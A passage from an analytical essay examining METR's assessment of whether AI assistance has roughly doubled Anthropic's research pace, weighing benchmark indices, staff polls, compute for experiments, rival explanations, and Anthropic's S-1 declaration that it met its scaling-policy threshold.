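Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. One is that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its later progress look too fast. The other is that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the lower figure could be misleading. The two explanations have opposite implications for the threshold, and the public data don't support one over the other.

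The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference between the two is large. He compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google did.

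An index could overstate what models do at work by a constant factor and still show the right rate of improvement. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a reason to doubt that a doubled slope on benchmarks means a doubled slope in useful research ability. However, the evidence comes from two companies other than Anthropic, and it is strongest against forecasts of very long autonomous tasks, which Anthropic's threshold doesn't require.

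METR's conclusion of "about twice" rests on the redacted measures, which its team had seen, as well as on the index. The index alone would be weak support, because its estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9. Most of the team found that the evidence as a whole pointed to about 2. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Evaluators are more persuasive when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they already thought, but readers still have to take that data on trust.

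### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI supplies 0.8 of the added 1, and other changes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its earlier rate.

The figure is a subjective judgment, and METR describes it as substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. Much of its reasoning for this is redacted.

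METR is more confident in ruling out larger training runs as a cause, because Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the chips that researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive, because each idea takes less labor and testing becomes the constraint. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for these chips brings AI's share below half.

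Greenblatt's formula for research speed, which Tadepalli adopts, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as fast, and the company gives them 2.5 times as many chips for experiments as they would otherwise have had. Research then goes 2.5 times as fast. Counted in doublings, labor supplies 55% of that gain and the chips supply 45%. Without the extra chips, researchers would have to be about 5.3 times as fast to achieve the same result.

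Whether those chips count as a separate cause depends on why the company bought them. If it would not have bought them without AI assistance, AI is also indirectly responsible for their contribution. Tadepalli concludes that someone deciding how to slow AI development would still want to separate the effect of chips from that of AI assistance, because a government can restrict chips more easily than it can restrict how researchers use a model. The distinction matters less for Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 45% could qualify.

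A more damaging objection appears on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The pace of frontier AI progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. That speed-up appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which showed a speed-up of about the same size in late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. Nobody credited coding agents for the first doubling, because agents were too weak then. nostalgebraist asks why the second shouldn't be explained by the same improvement in training, which reached Anthropic later.

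This fits the timing well, and it partly agrees with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since taken over as the main reason the pace has stayed high, but nostalgebraist's comparison suggests that no new cause is needed, because OpenAI's faster pace also stayed roughly constant after its break.

Scores from future models could help decide between these explanations. Anthropic's slope should tend to steepen as its models improve if AI assistance is the cause, but stay about where it is or fall back if the cause was a change in training methods. A year of scores after a single bend is too little to show which explanation is right, so the public evidence for AI's role in the speedup is much weaker than the public evidence that a speedup occurred.

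As METR understands it, AI can't yet make major advances in the core of model training without human help, though some researchers saw "signs of life" there, meaning early hints that it might soon. So the acceleration METR attributes to AI comes mostly from people doing research with AI's help, rather than from full automation.

### Twelve times faster, by emoji

In October Anthropic also asked its staff on Slack, the company's chat system, how much faster its most capable internal model made them. They voted with emoji reactions, and the average was about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

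Colleagues can usually see who has reacted on Slack and how the vote is going, and people who use a model heavily may be more likely to vote. A few very high votes could also have raised the average. The fourfold figure from the spring survey about Mythos Preview came from a different procedure, so the two numbers don't show that the benefit tripled in half a year.

The 12 is also a speed uplift, whereas the 2 is a progress acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, even a true serial labor acceleration of 12 for the staff would make progress only 2.9 times as fast, which is near the top of what METR thinks possible.

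Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the 12 more seriously, and gets there by starting from the other end:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute hasn't sped up. To double overall progress, algorithms must therefore improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
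2. Algorithms depend about equally on labor and on chips for experiments. Labor must then speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping it up for several months takes even more help. Cotra puts the labor speed-up needed today at around 10.

Cotra calls the last number very uncertain but notes that it agrees surprisingly well with the polls. I don't think the agreement adds much, because the calculation is very sensitive to the progress figure it starts from. If we leave out the third step and assume that two thirds of progress comes from research, a progress acceleration of 1.3 implies a labor speed-up of about 2, an acceleration of 2 implies about 6, and an acceleration of 3 implies 16. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of either 1.3 or 3, so a poll result of 3 would have fitted as well as 12.

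Cotra's argument also assumes that AI-assisted labor caused most of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right about chips, or nostalgebraist about training methods, a much smaller speed-up among researchers would explain the same progress, and the staff answer of 12 again looks like an overestimate. The argument does show that a high answer from staff is compatible with a doubling of progress. Anyone who believes that progress doubled and that AI caused the doubling should expect researchers' true speed-up to be well above 2.

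### From "imminently" to "met"

The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic planned to begin selling shares later in November.

Cotra thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause, which does appear to cross the threshold in the policy. Mowshowitz read the findings the same way and was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving similar warnings.

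This is less certain than it looks because the policy requires Anthropic to compare its pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025. If the company had once sustained a pace 20% faster than its average over METR's baseline period, the index estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't work out the right comparison.

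According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, who also co-founded the company, said in a post on X that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He thought AI was accelerating the company's research, but by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

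On November 10, in an amended S-1, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Three months earlier, it had put its central estimate just below 2.

The two statements are consistent. A company that estimates its present pace at 1.8 and expects the next model to help more has met the policy's threshold, even though its pace has not yet doubled. Uncertainty about past acceleration no longer held up the decision, because Anthropic did not have to accept METR's estimate, defend 1.9 against 1.4, or decide how much of the acceleration to credit to AI rather than chips.

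Because the threshold is meant as an early warning, it makes sense to act on a forecast, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. To establish a bend in the index beyond dispute, Anthropic would have had to wait for several more models, each of which might have helped build the next.

The same reasoning could have supported a declaration in August. Anthropic already thought it might plausibly have passed a factor of 2, its models were improving, and its policy already included the word "expect". Either its forecasts changed between August and November or it came to apply the word more strictly. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them, so the public cannot tell which.

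Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. METR disclosed that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticized redactions.
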